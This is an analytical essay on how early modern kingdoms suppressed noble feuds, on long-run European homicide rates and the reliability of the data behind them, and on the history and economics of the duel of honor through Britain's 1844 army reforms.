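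England had the strongest courts and still saw noble violence return, while Scotland suppressed most feuding through a process closer to supervised bargaining. Courts seem to have mattered most once nobles expected the king to back the courts. In 1614 the earl of Caithness had Lord Forbes's corn burned, then bought him off with a generous private settlement. The king told his council to prosecute anyway, and Caithness had to hand over the men who set the fire and give up his hereditary office of sheriff. According to Brown, the crown could never have managed this when feuding was at its height.

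All three kingdoms held superiors liable for their men. Charles VII's law of 1439 treated a captain who failed to punish a soldier's crime as if he had committed it himself. Scottish landowners had to sign bonds making them answerable for their men, and one of them, Forbes of Tolquhon, complained that he was paying for outlaws he couldn't control. Most landowners put up with the bonds because the alternative was a police force funded by taxes. Brown judges the bonds useful but weak, because the worst the king could do to a lord who ignored them was outlaw him, and in the 1590s outlawry meant little. Liability evidently worked only if the king could enforce it against the superior and the superior could restrain his men.

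Royal favor was another recurring influence, and it could start feuds as well as end them. Mar's feud deprived him of the post of chancellor, which should have discouraged other ambitious men. But the earl of Huntly rebelled three times and James still made him a marquis. In England, Henry VI worsened a quarrel between the earl of Devon and his rival by giving Devon an office in Cornwall that overlapped with one the rival already held. Rewards probably help keep the peace only when the ruler withholds them from people who break it.

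The three kingdoms differed most over compensation. By 1200, English law had made paying compensation nearly useless to a killer, whereas the Scottish government still encouraged it four centuries later. In 1616 the laird of Edzell agreed to pay 8,000 merks for the death of Lord Spynie, whom he had killed while trying to kill someone else. A kingdom could therefore end feuds while still allowing private settlements, provided that the king could reject a settlement or force the parties to accept one.

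Easily obtained pardons were a bigger problem. A Scottish father named Hay, whose son's killer had obtained a seven-year reprieve, warned the king that people would take revenge if getting a reprieve was easier than going to court in Edinburgh. The council responded in 1591 by requiring anyone with a pardon to compensate the victim's family. This preserved the king's power to pardon but made killing more expensive.

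Ending private war therefore seems to have required a king who could make great lords settle and enough nobles willing to support him, but not a standing army, early central courts or the abolition of compensation. But three kingdoms are far too few to separate the effects of these five factors, and the kingdoms weren't independent of each other. James copied the English system of justices of the peace in 1609. After he inherited the English throne in 1603, Scottish outlaws could no longer find safety across the border, so the union may account for some of what Brown attributes to James's laws.

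All three kingdoms also eventually succeeded, and a fair test would include kingdoms that tried the same methods and failed. The comparison provides little evidence about ordinary people, whose tavern fights and village quarrels accounted for most killings.

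## Homicide rates since the Middle Ages

Historians use homicide rates to find out whether ordinary people became less violent as private war declined. A homicide rate is the number of killings per 100,000 inhabitants per year.

### How historians calculate a medieval rate

In the late 1270s, royal judges held a court in London and inquired into every killing since their last visit 25 years earlier. Their clerks recorded 145 killings. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, uses these records to show how a homicide rate is calculated. The total comes to 5.8 killings a year, which in a city of about 40,000 people is an annual rate of roughly 15 per 100,000.

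Nobody counted the people, though. According to the Violence Research Centre's *The historical background*, estimates of London's population in the early fourteenth century range from 40,000 to 100,000. The centre uses a different source for killings, the rolls of the coroners, who investigated suspicious deaths. The surviving rolls contain 142 killings, or about 16 a year. The choice of population and source changes the result a great deal:

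| Assumed population | Rate from the judges' court (5.8 killings a year) | Rate from the coroners' rolls (16 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 15 | 40 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 27 |
| 80,000 | 7 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 6 | 16 |

London's rate could therefore have been anything from 6 to 40. The centre prefers a population estimate of 80,000, which gives a rate of 20. The gap between the two columns might mean that London became more violent after the 1270s, that it grew, or that coroners recorded deaths the judges never heard about. Newser's *'Murder Maps' Trace Bloodshed Across Medieval England* (2025) puts London's rate in 2023 at 1.2, about a fifth of the lowest medieval figure.

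### The long decline

The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr drew the first long-run curve of homicide rates in 1981. He fitted a smooth line to about thirty English estimates for the years before 1800 and modern figures for London. The line fell from about 20 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to 10 around 1600 and about 1 in the twentieth century.

Eisner, a criminologist at Cambridge, collected about 390 estimates from more than ninety publications covering much of western Europe. His averages, in homicides per 100,000 people per year, are 32 for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 41 for the fifteenth, 19 for the sixteenth, 11 for the seventeenth, 3.2 for the eighteenth and 1.4 for the twentieth. He concludes that homicide fell by a factor of between 10 and 50 from the fifteenth century to the twentieth.

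The fall came at different times in different places, as his regional averages show. An asterisk marks an average of fewer than five estimates.

| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 11 | 32* |
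| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7* | 12* |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 8* | 9 |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Homicide rates seem to have fallen first in England and the Low Countries. Sweden's decline started later and was faster. Around 1600, Stockholm and two smaller towns in the kingdom still had rates of 30 to 60, but when Sweden's national death statistics began in the middle of the eighteenth century, the rate for the whole country was only 1.3. In Italy the steepest fall came after the middle of the nineteenth century. In the early 1880s the rate was still 45 in the district of Palermo, compared with under 4 in the district of Milan.

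Two local series matter more than the rest because they cover such long periods. J. S. Cockburn counted homicide charges in Kent, in southeast England, from 1560 to 1985 and found that the rate fell roughly tenfold, from between 3 and 6 per 100,000 people a year to between 0.3 and 0.7. Pieter Spierenburg found that Amsterdam's homicide rate fell from about 50 in the fifteenth century to about 1 in the nineteenth, though it rose from about 4 in the late seventeenth century to 10 in the first half of the eighteenth.

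Eisner later used national statistics, which are much more reliable, to follow seventeen countries from as early as 1840 in *Modernity Strikes Back* (2008). In the nine with the most complete records, the average rate fell from about 2.3 in the 1880s to 0.8 in the 1950s, then rose until the early 1990s. By 2014 his database also held more than 800 local estimates from before national statistics began. In a 2017 lecture, *From the Past to the Future of Violence*, he gave the rule of thumb that homicide halved every century between 1400 and 2000. Over six centuries that is a 64-fold fall, more than he had claimed in 2003.

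Steven Pinker popularized these figures in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, where he uses them to argue that nearly every kind of violence has declined. The data cover Europe, and the United States has followed a different path. Pinker practically equates the fall in homicide with the "civilizing process", a theory that attributes the fall to strong states and commerce. That goes well beyond the data, because homicide rates alone can't show why they fell.

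### Problems with the numbers

Several historians think the graph itself is unreliable. England has the best evidence of any country, yet almost no English records from about 1350 to 1559 are good enough to calculate a homicide rate from, so a curve drawn across that period joins points about 200 years apart.

The sources also measure different things. Coroners counted bodies, courts counted defendants, and German towns listed men they had banished. A killing by three men adds one to a coroner's count but can add three to a court's. The German average in the table falls from 37 to 16 in the fifteenth century, but Eisner thinks the drop probably reflects a change in the records. Towns stopped banishing suspects without a trial, so the later figures leave out many killers who ran away.

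Amsterdam's surviving records of body inspections resume in 1666, after a gap of several decades. From then on they give only the medical cause of death, so Spierenburg had to judge from the injuries whether each death was a homicide. This method works well enough for a knife wound in the back, but a single bullet wound or a blow to the head could also result from an accident or a suicide.

Historians also tend to trust high figures more than low ones. Carl Hammer had six years of coroners' rolls for fourteenth-century Oxford, but he left out the first and last years because they recorded few killings and he judged them incomplete. His famous rate of 110 per 100,000 people a year is therefore based on four years in a town of about 6,000, which implies only about 26 killings. The University of Cambridge's *Medieval Murder Maps* later estimated a rate of 60 to 75 for Oxford, assuming a slightly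 larger population.

Nuremberg is a worse case. Martin Schüßler calculated fourteenth-century homicide rates of between 20 and 65 for the town, using only the years in which its records mention a killing. Many of the years he left out have entries for other crimes, so clerks were clearly keeping records then. Including those years lowers the average to 7.5. Eisner didn't adopt Schüßler's method, but his figure for Nuremberg is still 20.

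Spierenburg said openly that he would accept high early homicide figures as evidence of a trend but would draw no conclusion from early figures that were lower than he expected. This is partly reasonable, because lost records can only reduce a count, but a historian who follows this rule could never discover that a medieval town was peaceful.

Population estimates add further error. James Given estimated the population of thirteenth-century England by multiplying the number of households in the Domesday Book, a survey from 1086, by 5 to include everyone in them and then by 2.5 to allow for later growth. For Augsburg, the database uses the same population from 1338 to 1399, although the plague arrived in 1349 and may have killed a third of the town. Small places can also have high rates from very few deaths. The Swedish town of Vadstena had about 400 inhabitants in the seventeenth century,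 so one killing every two years was enough to produce its rate of 120 per 100,000.

Better population figures can drastically change estimates of homicide rates. Cockburn thought that Hertfordshire had about 12,000 people around 1600, but later research suggests about 58,000. Using the later figure cuts the county's early seventeenth-century homicide rate from 17.4 to 3.6. The same kind of correction reduces the rate for Sussex from 8.9 to 2.4.

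However, these two corrections only partly count against a long decline. They lower the rates for around 1600 but leave the medieval rates unchanged, so the fall before 1600 becomes larger and the fall after it smaller. This places more of the decline in the period for which England has almost no evidence.

### The effect of medicine

Modern surgeons save many people who would have died of the same wound in 1320, so homicide rates may have fallen partly because fewer victims die of their wounds. Eric Monkkonen proposed estimating this effect from how long victims lived after being wounded. Most of those who died within an hour or two would probably die today as well, while most of those who survived for a day before dying could now be saved.

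The London coroners usually recorded how long the victim lived. Of the 142 victims, 55 died at once or within two hours, and 54 lived more than a day. London's homicide rate would have been about 8 instead of 20 if modern hospitals had saved everyone who lived beyond two hours, and about 12 if they had saved only those who lived more than a day. Both figures are still many times today's rate.

Medicine also improved too late to explain most of the decline. Few historians think it made much difference to wounded people before the late nineteenth century, and by then rates in northern Europe had already fallen to about 2 per 100,000. Medicine matters more for recent trends. Eisner cites an estimate that the American homicide rate in the late 1990s would have been up to three times higher with the medicine of 1960.

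Changes in weapons complicate the comparison. Guns make killing easier now, but killers in medieval London used knives or swords in 68% of cases, according to Violence Research Centre figures. Many men carried such weapons, and a man who loses his temper is more likely to kill someone if he is carrying a blade. Part of the decline in homicide may therefore have happened because men stopped carrying blades, rather than because they quarreled less.

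### Which claims survive

Eisner replies that several hundred estimates from very different records consistently show a decline, and that an error of about 50% hardly matters when the fall is at least tenfold. He also thinks the true decline was larger than the estimates show, because early courts missed so many killers. In Amsterdam, perhaps only one killing in ten brought a suspect to court.

This is a good answer to the charge that the numbers are random, but a weaker one to the charge that researchers preferred high medieval figures, because that mistake biases many estimates upward. In Nuremberg it could account for a factor of two to three. To explain the whole decline, the bias would have to be much larger and affect nearly all the estimates.

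The best-supported claim is that homicide fell in northwestern Europe during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Records from Kent, Stockholm, Amsterdam and several other places show this decline, despite an interruption in Amsterdam after 1700, and the critics accept it. Medieval London also very likely had several times as many killings per head as London does today.

The evidence for a steady fall from 1400 is much weaker. Other English regions typically had rates of 8 to 25 in the fourteenth century, and Kent had 3 to 6 after 1560. English homicide probably fell in between, but nobody knows when. Eisner himself wrote in 2008 that the decline probably began in the late sixteenth century. Peter King found a later reversal in parts of northern England and Scotland, where rates rose for decades in the early nineteenth century, often in fast-growing industrial towns.

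Good evidence from Kent supports a tenfold fall in homicide rates, but estimates of a fiftyfold fall depend on the least reliable medieval figures.

### Which killings became rarer

The sex and age of killers changed little as homicide rates fell. Across Europe over 800 years, women typically committed between 5% and 12% of homicides, excluding the killing of infants. Men in their twenties were heavily overrepresented as far back as the sources go. So the decline can't have come mainly from a change in how many women killed, and it probably didn't come from a change that affected only the young, such as later marriage.

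Women's share of homicide victims rose from 7% before 1600, when the typical homicide rate was about 30 per 100,000 inhabitants, to 27% in the eighteenth century, when the rate was about 3. On these figures, killings of men fell from about 28 per 100,000 inhabitants to about 2, while killings of women fell only from about 2 to just under 1.

The contrast between relatives and other victims is even greater. In thirteenth-century England, about 5% of killings took place within the family, and the overall rate was 22 per 100,000 people. In the 1850s and 1860s, the share was 55% and the rate was about 1. The rate of killings within the family therefore roughly halved, while the rate of all other killings fell more than fortyfold. Medieval officials may have missed some deaths at home, but hardly enough to explain that difference.

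Public fights between men nearly disappeared. In fourteenth-century London, two thirds of killings took place in streets, markets and other public places. Most happened in the evening, and more happened on Sunday than on any other day. In sixteenth-century Arras, in what is now northern France, 45% of killings happened in or just outside a tavern. The decline continued after national statistics began. The rate at which Swiss men in their twenties were killed fell from 7.1 around 1880 to 0.4 around 1960.

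Some of these fights looked like small feuds. One Sunday night in November 1325, twelve London goldsmiths who had a quarrel with the saddlers' guild waited on Cheapside to beat up its members. They attacked a saddler named John of Vyse with a sword, an axe and a staff.

### Did the elite stop first?

Wealthy people in the Middle Ages were at least as violent as everyone else. In Venice between 1324 and 1406, nobles made up 4% of the population but 22% of those accused of assault and 20% of those accused of rape. Their share of murders was also 4%. The courts may have overlooked violence among the poor, which would exaggerate the nobles' part. The University of Cambridge project describes a London case in which the noblewoman Ela Fitzpayne had a relative and close associates kill a man named Forde near St Paul's Cathedral, in front of the evening crowds.

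In northern Europe this began to change after about 1550. Spierenburg argues that Amsterdam's homicide rate fell after 1620 because wealthy, churchgoing citizens gave up violence, while poorer men went on fighting with knives. Nobles elsewhere took longer to give it up. Sardinia's nobles, who numbered about 6,000, committed 51 recorded killings between 1767 and 1789. Their rate of 37 per 100,000 a year was about the same as the rate for the whole island.

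To measure the change among elites more systematically, Eisner coded the lives of 1,628 European monarchs who ruled between 600 and 1800, and 25,621 entries for men in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*. Killings in both groups became rarer before ordinary homicide fell. He takes this as support for the view that rulers must control violent elites before the wider population becomes peaceful.

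The order of events fits that view, but the samples are imperfect evidence for it. Rivals killed kings to take their thrones, which is a different problem from feuding between neighbors. The dictionary includes people because they were famous, and some may have been famous partly because they were murdered. Its later entries presumably also include more writers and scientists, who were less likely than medieval earls to be killed. Some of the apparent fall could therefore come from a change in who counted as prominent.

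### Did homicide fall too late for the feud bans to explain it?

Homicide did not drop soon after feuds were banned, which suggests that the bans did not directly reduce killing. Maximilian abolished the feud in 1495, but the average homicide rate for Germany and Switzerland was 11 in the sixteenth century and still 11 in the early seventeenth. In Cologne, which has the best German records, violent deaths per head stayed roughly level until about 1700. Frankfurt's rate rose from about 7.5 in the early eighteenth century to 11, then fell to 2 in the second half of the century.

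This isn't surprising, because few people could declare a feud, and even a perfectly enforced ban on feuds would not have stopped knife fights between ordinary people.

A different legal change fits the timing better. Into the sixteenth century, many continental towns treated a killing in a fight as a misfortune that the families could settle with money. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen fatally stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honorable manslaughter", and Oechen paid a fine and went on living respectably. Zurich abandoned the idea of honorable manslaughter between about 1480 and 1530, after long legal and political conflict. Over the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, other authorities also took such cases away from families and began to treat the killer as a criminal.

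England is a difficult case for this explanation, because its kings had made homicide a crime for royal judges by the late twelfth century, yet English towns were still very violent in the fourteenth. The likely reason is that killers were seldom punished. The Independent on Saturday's *Medieval England’s murder hot spots revealed in new ‘killer map’* (2025) reports that most killers in London, York and Oxford went unpunished, and Newser reports that only 23% of the killings led to an arrest. Since the certainty of punishment probably deters people more than its severity, the threat of hanging would have had a limited effect when few killers were caught. A count of how often killers were caught in 1400, 1500 and 1600 would show whether capture became more likely before killing became less common, but that count is missing.

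The bans might still have reduced homicide indirectly, if people who copied the nobles' manners stopped fighting after the nobles had stopped fighting each other. But if that process can take two hundred years, it is compatible with almost any date for the fall in homicide, so the timing is only weak evidence of an indirect effect.

### Competing explanations

Historians who want a single theory usually start with the German sociologist Norbert Elias, who published *The Civilizing Process* in 1939. He argued that two changes led Europeans to control their impulses. Kings took over the use of force and turned warriors into courtiers, who advanced by tact and planning rather than by fighting. Trade also made people depend on more and more strangers, which rewarded those who could keep their temper. In his account, the new habits began at court and spread to the lower classes until restraint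 became automatic.

Elias wrote decades before anyone had plotted homicide rates, but he was right that violence had declined. His theory also fits the evidence that elites became peaceful first and that public fights declined most. Modern research supports part of his psychological explanation, since violent offenders today tend to be impulsive. But nobody can measure the self-control of medieval people. Many medieval fights also followed a script of insults, challenges and pauses for drinking, so they were less impulsive than they look.

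The evidence fits the part about the state less well. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which never had a strong central monarchy, and in England, which had a small army and few officials. Italian cities had up to one policeman for every 145 inhabitants but remained violent. Nor did rulers reduce homicide by executing more people. In *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios*, Eisner compares executions in seventeen European series with homicide and finds that both declined over the long run.

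The theory also does not easily explain why homicide rose in most of western Europe from the 1960s to the early 1990s, while states were growing, trade was expanding and the region was at peace. Some of Elias's followers call this a "decivilizing process", but Eisner points out that the term may only rename the increase without explaining it.

Eisner suggests that trust in the state matters more than its power to coerce. In Rome, for instance, Peter Blastenbrei found a deep rift between the authorities and the population, whereas northern Europeans increasingly accepted the state as legitimate. This is plausible, but trust and coercion are hard to separate. When people trust a court, witnesses come forward and victims sue instead of taking revenge, so the court can punish more killers with the same staff.

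Protestantism can't have been necessary for homicide to decline, because Brussels stayed Catholic and its rate still fell from about 20 in the fifteenth century to about 10 in the sixteenth and 4 or 5 in the seventeenth. The early declines in England, the Dutch Republic and Sweden did all take place in Protestant countries, where preachers demanded sobriety and self-examination. Historians of Sweden have linked the fall there after about 1630 to the Lutheran church's teaching on sin and human dignity. Religious discipline in general is harder to rule out as a cause, because Catholic reformers also tried to discipline their parishioners.

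About forty years before Elias, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim explained the decline in homicide by the rise of individualism. In his view, people killed because they felt a sacred duty to their group, and the vendetta was the clearest example. As they came to see themselves as individuals, they no longer felt obliged to avenge an insult to the family. This would explain why fights such as the one between the goldsmiths and the saddlers died out. The explanation is hard to test because it requires a measure of individualism that doesn't depend on how people behaved in quarrels.

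Eisner compared homicide rates with the number of books printed per person, a proxy for literacy, in European regions between 1450 and 1800. Book production accounted for 54% of the variation in homicide rates (both on a logarithmic scale). He suggests that reading trained people in self-control. But books became more common almost everywhere over these centuries while killing became rarer, and any two such trends will be strongly correlated whether or not one caused the other.

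Commerce has a similar problem as an explanation. England and the Netherlands were rich trading countries with early declines, but Florence and Venice were among the great trading cities of medieval Europe, and studies of Italian cities and Valencia give medieval rates between 10 and 150. Brown and Eisner find in *Our medieval murder maps reveal the surprising geography of violence* that affluent and prestigious districts of English cities often had the most killings. Cheapside, a main shopping street, was one of London's two worst areas. Markets brought strangers together, which gave them more chances to fight unless something else restrained them. Eisner, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Spatial Dynamics of Homicide in Medieval English Cities* that changes in how towns governed and organized such spaces may have helped reduce killing.

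The fights that became rare were public ones between men, often over insults, which points most clearly to honor as the explanation for the decline. From about the middle of the seventeenth century, northern Europeans also became less alarmed by insults, which had once filled the courts. In terms of the earlier model, the reputational reward for fighting fell. But it isn't clear whether men stopped fighting because insults mattered less, or insults came to matter less because fewer men were willing to fight over them.

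## The rise and end of the duel of honor

Dueling spread just as kings were getting private war under control. It was illegal almost everywhere, yet it lasted more than 250 years in England, where it took hold around 1590, and about 350 years in France.

Kings may have tolerated duels because private war was worse. A lord at private war brought his servants and tenants and might ambush his enemy, whereas a duel usually endangered only the two men who had quarreled. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei (2012), in *Dueling for Honor and Identity Economics*, add that dueling also appealed to nobles. Great lords who had lost their private armies could use it to show that they hadn't surrendered to the king. Poor squires liked it because a duke who insulted one of them was supposed to accept his challenge, which made the two men equals for the length of the duel.

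### From insult to pistol shots

Most duels began with an insult, often in a newspaper. *Mend it, don't end it* (Ahn, Sandford and Shea, 2010) describes the American procedure. The offended man wrote to demand a retraction. If he didn't get one, he either let the matter drop or sent a challenge. Each man's seconds then looked for wording that would satisfy both sides. If they failed, they settled the time, place and rules, and the challenged man chose the weapons. The two men usually fired one shot each from about 30 feet, and the seconds then discussed whether to continue.

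A man who refused a duel could expect his challenger to "post" him, or denounce him in public notices. When Congressman John Randolph declined to fight James Wilkinson, Wilkinson put up notices all over Washington calling him a scoundrel and a coward. Proposing absurd weapons was one of the few honorable ways out. Senator Crittenden of Kentucky accepted a challenge on condition that they fight with field howitzers across the Rio Grande and that his opponent supply them, and the duel never took place.

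*The taming of the duel* (Shoemaker, 2002) reports that seconds in late seventeenth-century London often joined the fight. When the duke of Buckingham and Lord Shrewsbury fought with two companions each, all six were wounded and two died. A century later, a second's job was to prevent the duel or stop it after a shot or two. Some seconds secretly loaded the pistols with too little powder.

Pistols replaced swords in London during the second half of the eighteenth century, partly because many gentlemen no longer knew how to fence. Gunsmiths made dueling pistols more accurate, but the rules kept duelists from taking advantage of it. Aiming carefully or practicing beforehand was bad form, and rifled barrels were unacceptable. Increasingly, both men fired together on a signal. The duel became less a contest of skill than a test of whether a man would stand still while someone shot at him. The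 politician John Wilkes refused to tell Lord Talbot whether he had written an attack on him, but admitted it immediately after they exchanged shots.

Only gentlemen could duel. Prussia's law code of 1794 reserved dueling for nobles and officers and treated armed fights between other civilians as ordinary crimes. By the end of the nineteenth century, German students and professionals were also accepted as duelists, but the socialist leader August Bebel estimated that only 5% of German men qualified. In London, a clergyman named Bate settled his quarrel with a boxing match because it was improper for a clergyman to use a sword or pistol.

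### How many duels, and how many deaths?

Nobody kept a register of duels, and the early French figures are especially poor. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei add up estimates for the peak periods between 1562 and 1653 to get 39,000 deaths. They list 6,000 deaths for 1604 to 1607, but the historian they cite reported 6,000 royal pardons over a decade. Another 25,000 of the deaths in their total matches an estimate of 500 deaths a year multiplied by fifty years. They acknowledge that no exact and reliable statistics exist.

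London's records are better. Corfield reports in *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling* that Shoemaker identified 236 duels in the London area between 1660 and 1830, fewer than 1.5 a year. The average was 4.5 a year between 1776 and 1800, but part of the increase may reflect the growth of newspapers. Historians disagree about whether dueling was rising or falling before 1660. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei see a resurgence in England between 1644 and 1655, whereas Shoemaker thinks dueling declined until the monarchy returned in 1660.

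The table converts the usable figures into the share of fighters who died, assuming two fighters per duel and no more than one death.

| Place and period | Frequency | Fighters killed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, sword duels after 1660 | Fewer than 2 duels a year on average, with any weapon | More than 20% | Shoemaker; Corfield |
| London, pistol duels, mostly after 1760 | 4 or 5 duels a year at the peak, with any weapon | About a third of the rate for swords | Shoemaker; Corfield |
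| France, 1827–1834 | More than 100 a year | Up to 12% | Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei |
| United States, estimate from 1836 | Unknown | 7% | Ahn and colleagues |
| France, 1880s | 43 recorded fights a year; perhaps 200 in reality | Just under 2% | Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei |
| Germany, late nineteenth century | Fewer than in France | About 10% | Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei |

Most of these percentages are probably too high, because duels in which nobody was hurt were less likely to be recorded. The contrast between France and Germany is still large enough to take seriously. In the 1880s nine in ten French duels used the épée, a light sword, and usually ended at first blood. Three quarters of German duels were fought with pistols, at close range and with several exchanges of fire. Pistols had made dueling safer in London, so the rules evidently mattered more than the weapon.

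### Dueling as a test of trustworthiness

Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, think intelligent people ran this risk over insults because duels helped to show who could be trusted with public office. Under patronage, ministers filled high posts through personal connections. A patron wanted men who had invested heavily in their relationships and good name, because they had the most to lose by betraying him. But much of this investment, which Allen and Reed call social capital, was invisible to outsiders.

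A duel could reveal how much a man valued his place in polite society. Suppose that staying in it is worth 100 to a man who has spent years building ties there, but only 20 to an opportunist. Each values his life at 1,000, and a duel carries a 5% risk of death, so the expected loss from fighting is 50 for either man. If society expels anyone who refuses a challenge, the first man fights and the opportunist backs out, and patrons learn whom to avoid. With these numbers, the test works only if the risk of death is between 2% and 10%. Below 2% the opportunist fights too, and above 10% neither man fights.

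Once governments choose officials by merit, patrons no longer need the test and the duel should disappear.

Some of the evidence fits this model well. A test of commitment shouldn't depend on marksmanship, which would explain why the rules discouraged aiming and practice. The model also explains why duelists excluded commoners, who weren't candidates for high office. But other theories explain the exclusion equally well. The legal scholar Eric Posner, for instance, has suggested that nobles kept up dueling as a barrier against commoners, who were less able to train their sons for it.

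The fall in lethality is harder to judge. If a place in society becomes less valuable, the risk of death in a duel has to fall too, or honest men will refuse to fight. That could explain the fall in London. But French dueling was booming in the 1880s, when a duelist's risk of death was under 2%, too low to have screened out many opportunists.

Timing is the biggest problem for the model. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei object that the French and Germans were still dueling in the late nineteenth century, although both countries had professional bureaucracies by then. Britain, by contrast, saw its last duels about twenty years before it opened most of its civil service to competitive examination in 1870 and stopped selling army commissions in 1871. Patronage had been weakening for decades by then, so the model could still be partly right about Britain. Testing it properly would require a measure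 of how much patronage mattered in each country, which the dates don't provide.

### Identity and libel

Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei themselves argue that people make the most effort to prove who they are when they are least sure of it. This described France's petty nobles in the sixteenth century, who had titles but little money and were losing their military role, and the French and German middle classes in the nineteenth. By dueling, a French journalist showed that he was any nobleman's equal, and a German showed that he belonged to the same honorable caste as army officers. On this account, English manufacturers had enough wealth and political influence not to need the aristocracy's habits, and the English elite saw dueling as lawless.

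This explanation fits the dates better than the screening model does. It also fits Shoemaker's finding that few London duelists came from the middle class, even at the end of the eighteenth century. But it's difficult to refute, because much of the evidence for what dueling meant in each country is how people there behaved. Hassani-Mahmooei and Vahabi ran a related simulation of a hundred years in which 200 agents choose whether to ignore a quarrel, go to court, or fight a lethal or non-lethal duel. The agents learn from what has worked for them and for others in their circle. The two economists report that the results are consistent with the history of all three countries. That shows the explanation is coherent, but a model this complex could probably fit several different histories.

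Ahn and colleagues model two politicians competing for a prize. Each first decides how moderate a position to take, then how much to libel his rival, and finally whether to challenge him to a duel. A duel makes the public take the libel less seriously. In their worked example, it halves the effect of libel but carries a 2.5% risk of death for each man.

The outcome depends on how far apart the rivals' real views are. In 59% of pairings, the views are close enough that the threat of a duel changes nothing. In 28%, the more extreme man, who has more reason to libel, holds back just enough to avoid a challenge, and libel falls by about two thirds. In the remaining 13%, he libels anyway and they fight. Overall, libel is a quarter lower than under an effective ban. If the risk of death is 4.5%, nobody fights and libel is still 12% lower. Ahn and colleagues conclude that banning duels is never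 the best policy, provided that the public accepts a duel as an answer to libel and the authorities can adjust how deadly it is.

The first condition matters most. Fighting a duel doesn't show that an accusation is false, and "libel" in this model includes negative campaigning of any kind, so the threat of a duel would silence true accusations as well. French politicians whose reputations suffered in the Panama Canal scandal of 1892 fought duels to defend their honor, an option that a corrupt politician would also want. The threat didn't keep the peace very well in practice either. Ahn and colleagues found 54 American senators who had taken some part in an affair of honor, about a fifth of all those from states that tolerated dueling. At least 41 of them had been shot at by an opponent, and three died.

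### Why harsh penalties failed

When only an insult is at stake, the earlier inequality reduces to whether R, the reputational term, exceeds the cost of fighting plus the expected penalty (c + pF). For most duelists, R was mainly the loss of reputation they avoided by fighting. British officers refused to speak, except on duty, to a colleague who had declined a challenge, and an officer whose courage nobody trusted had little future in the army.

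Suppose an officer would lose 100 by refusing a duel. With the earlier figures, the risk to his life from fighting amounts to a loss of 50, so he fights unless the expected penalty is above 50. The officer values his life at 1,000, so to deter him the king would have to execute more than one duelist in twenty, which would make the law more dangerous than the duel.

No king kept that up. In 1627 François de Montmorency-Bouteville, who had already fought about twenty duels, returned from exile and fought another in broad daylight on the Place Royale in Paris, in defiance of a recent edict. Louis XIII and his minister Richelieu had him beheaded despite pleas from some of the greatest families in France. But Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei list another peak in dueling from 1631 to 1633, and they associate the lull that followed with France's entry into the Thirty Years' War. They list no peak for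 the late 1620s, so the execution may have had some effect, but the estimates are too rough to tell.

One famous execution raises F, but French kings had kept p close to zero by issuing thousands of pardons. A severe law could even increase R, because defying it took more courage. The historian François Billacois thinks French nobles dueled partly to show that they would not submit to the king's orders.

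The people who were supposed to enforce the law often shared the duelists' values. In London, a man who killed his opponent in a fair duel could expect a pardon or a token punishment for manslaughter. The governor who signed Georgia's ban in 1809 had killed a man in a duel. Alabama's legislature passed a special act to protect one congressman from prosecution.

French courts treated dueling as no crime until 1837, when prosecutors became able to charge duelists under the ordinary criminal law. Juries heard cases arising from 34 duels between 1837 and 1842 and acquitted every time. Yet recorded dueling deaths fell from an average of 24 a year in 1827–1834 to fewer than 6 a year in 1839–1843. The threat of prosecution may have pushed duelists toward safer methods, even without convictions. But a widely accepted dueling code had also recommended stopping at first blood in 1836, and there are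 no figures for 1835 to 1838 that might show whether deaths fell before the legal change.

Better civil courts didn't solve the problem either. Ahn and colleagues cite the legal scholar C. A. Harwell Wells's argument that a Southern gentleman who sued for libel admitted weakness and cowardice, because he implied that money could repair his honor. He could therefore lose R even if he won damages.

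A more promising idea was to bar duelists from public office. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that this gave a gentleman an honorable excuse to decline a duel, since he could say his first duty was to serve his country. Kentucky adopted such a rule in the nineteenth century, and in 2010 its officials still had to swear that they had never fought a duel. But Southern politicians kept dueling until the Civil War, so an excuse evidently wasn't enough while voters and colleagues admired men who fought.

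### How Britain gave it up

In London, approval of dueling declined long before the practice ended. Ordinary people frequently tried to stop duels. When two Americans met to duel in Hyde Park early one summer morning, several men who had been bathing in the Serpentine ran naked to separate them but arrived too late. Duelists moved from public squares to remote heaths, and some lied to their families about how they had been wounded. Shoemaker concludes that duelists were performing for an ever smaller audience, in which army officers were the most important group.

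Newspapers also gave gentlemen another way to defend themselves. The politician Charles James Fox privately assured William Adam that he had meant no offense but refused to say so in print, so Adam challenged him to a duel.

The decisive changes came in the 1840s. In July 1843 Lieutenant Alexander Munro shot his brother-in-law, Lieutenant-Colonel David Fawcett, in a duel in north London after a family quarrel about money. Fawcett died two days later. The public was appalled, and the government refused his widow a pension. In 1844 it revised the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code. Officers who fought, sent a challenge or failed to prevent a duel risked dismissal. The new articles also declared that an honorable man apologizes when he is wrong and accepts an apology when offered one, and that officers who refused a challenge were not disgraced.

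This rule was much better designed than the threat of hanging. A court-martial might actually impose dismissal. The rule also reversed the incentive behind R, because an officer who had dueled to keep his position in the army would now lose it for dueling. Officers' opinions were harder to change than the rules, but 35 generals and admirals had helped found an anti-dueling association in 1843, so a junior officer could see that some of the men above him no longer admired dueling.

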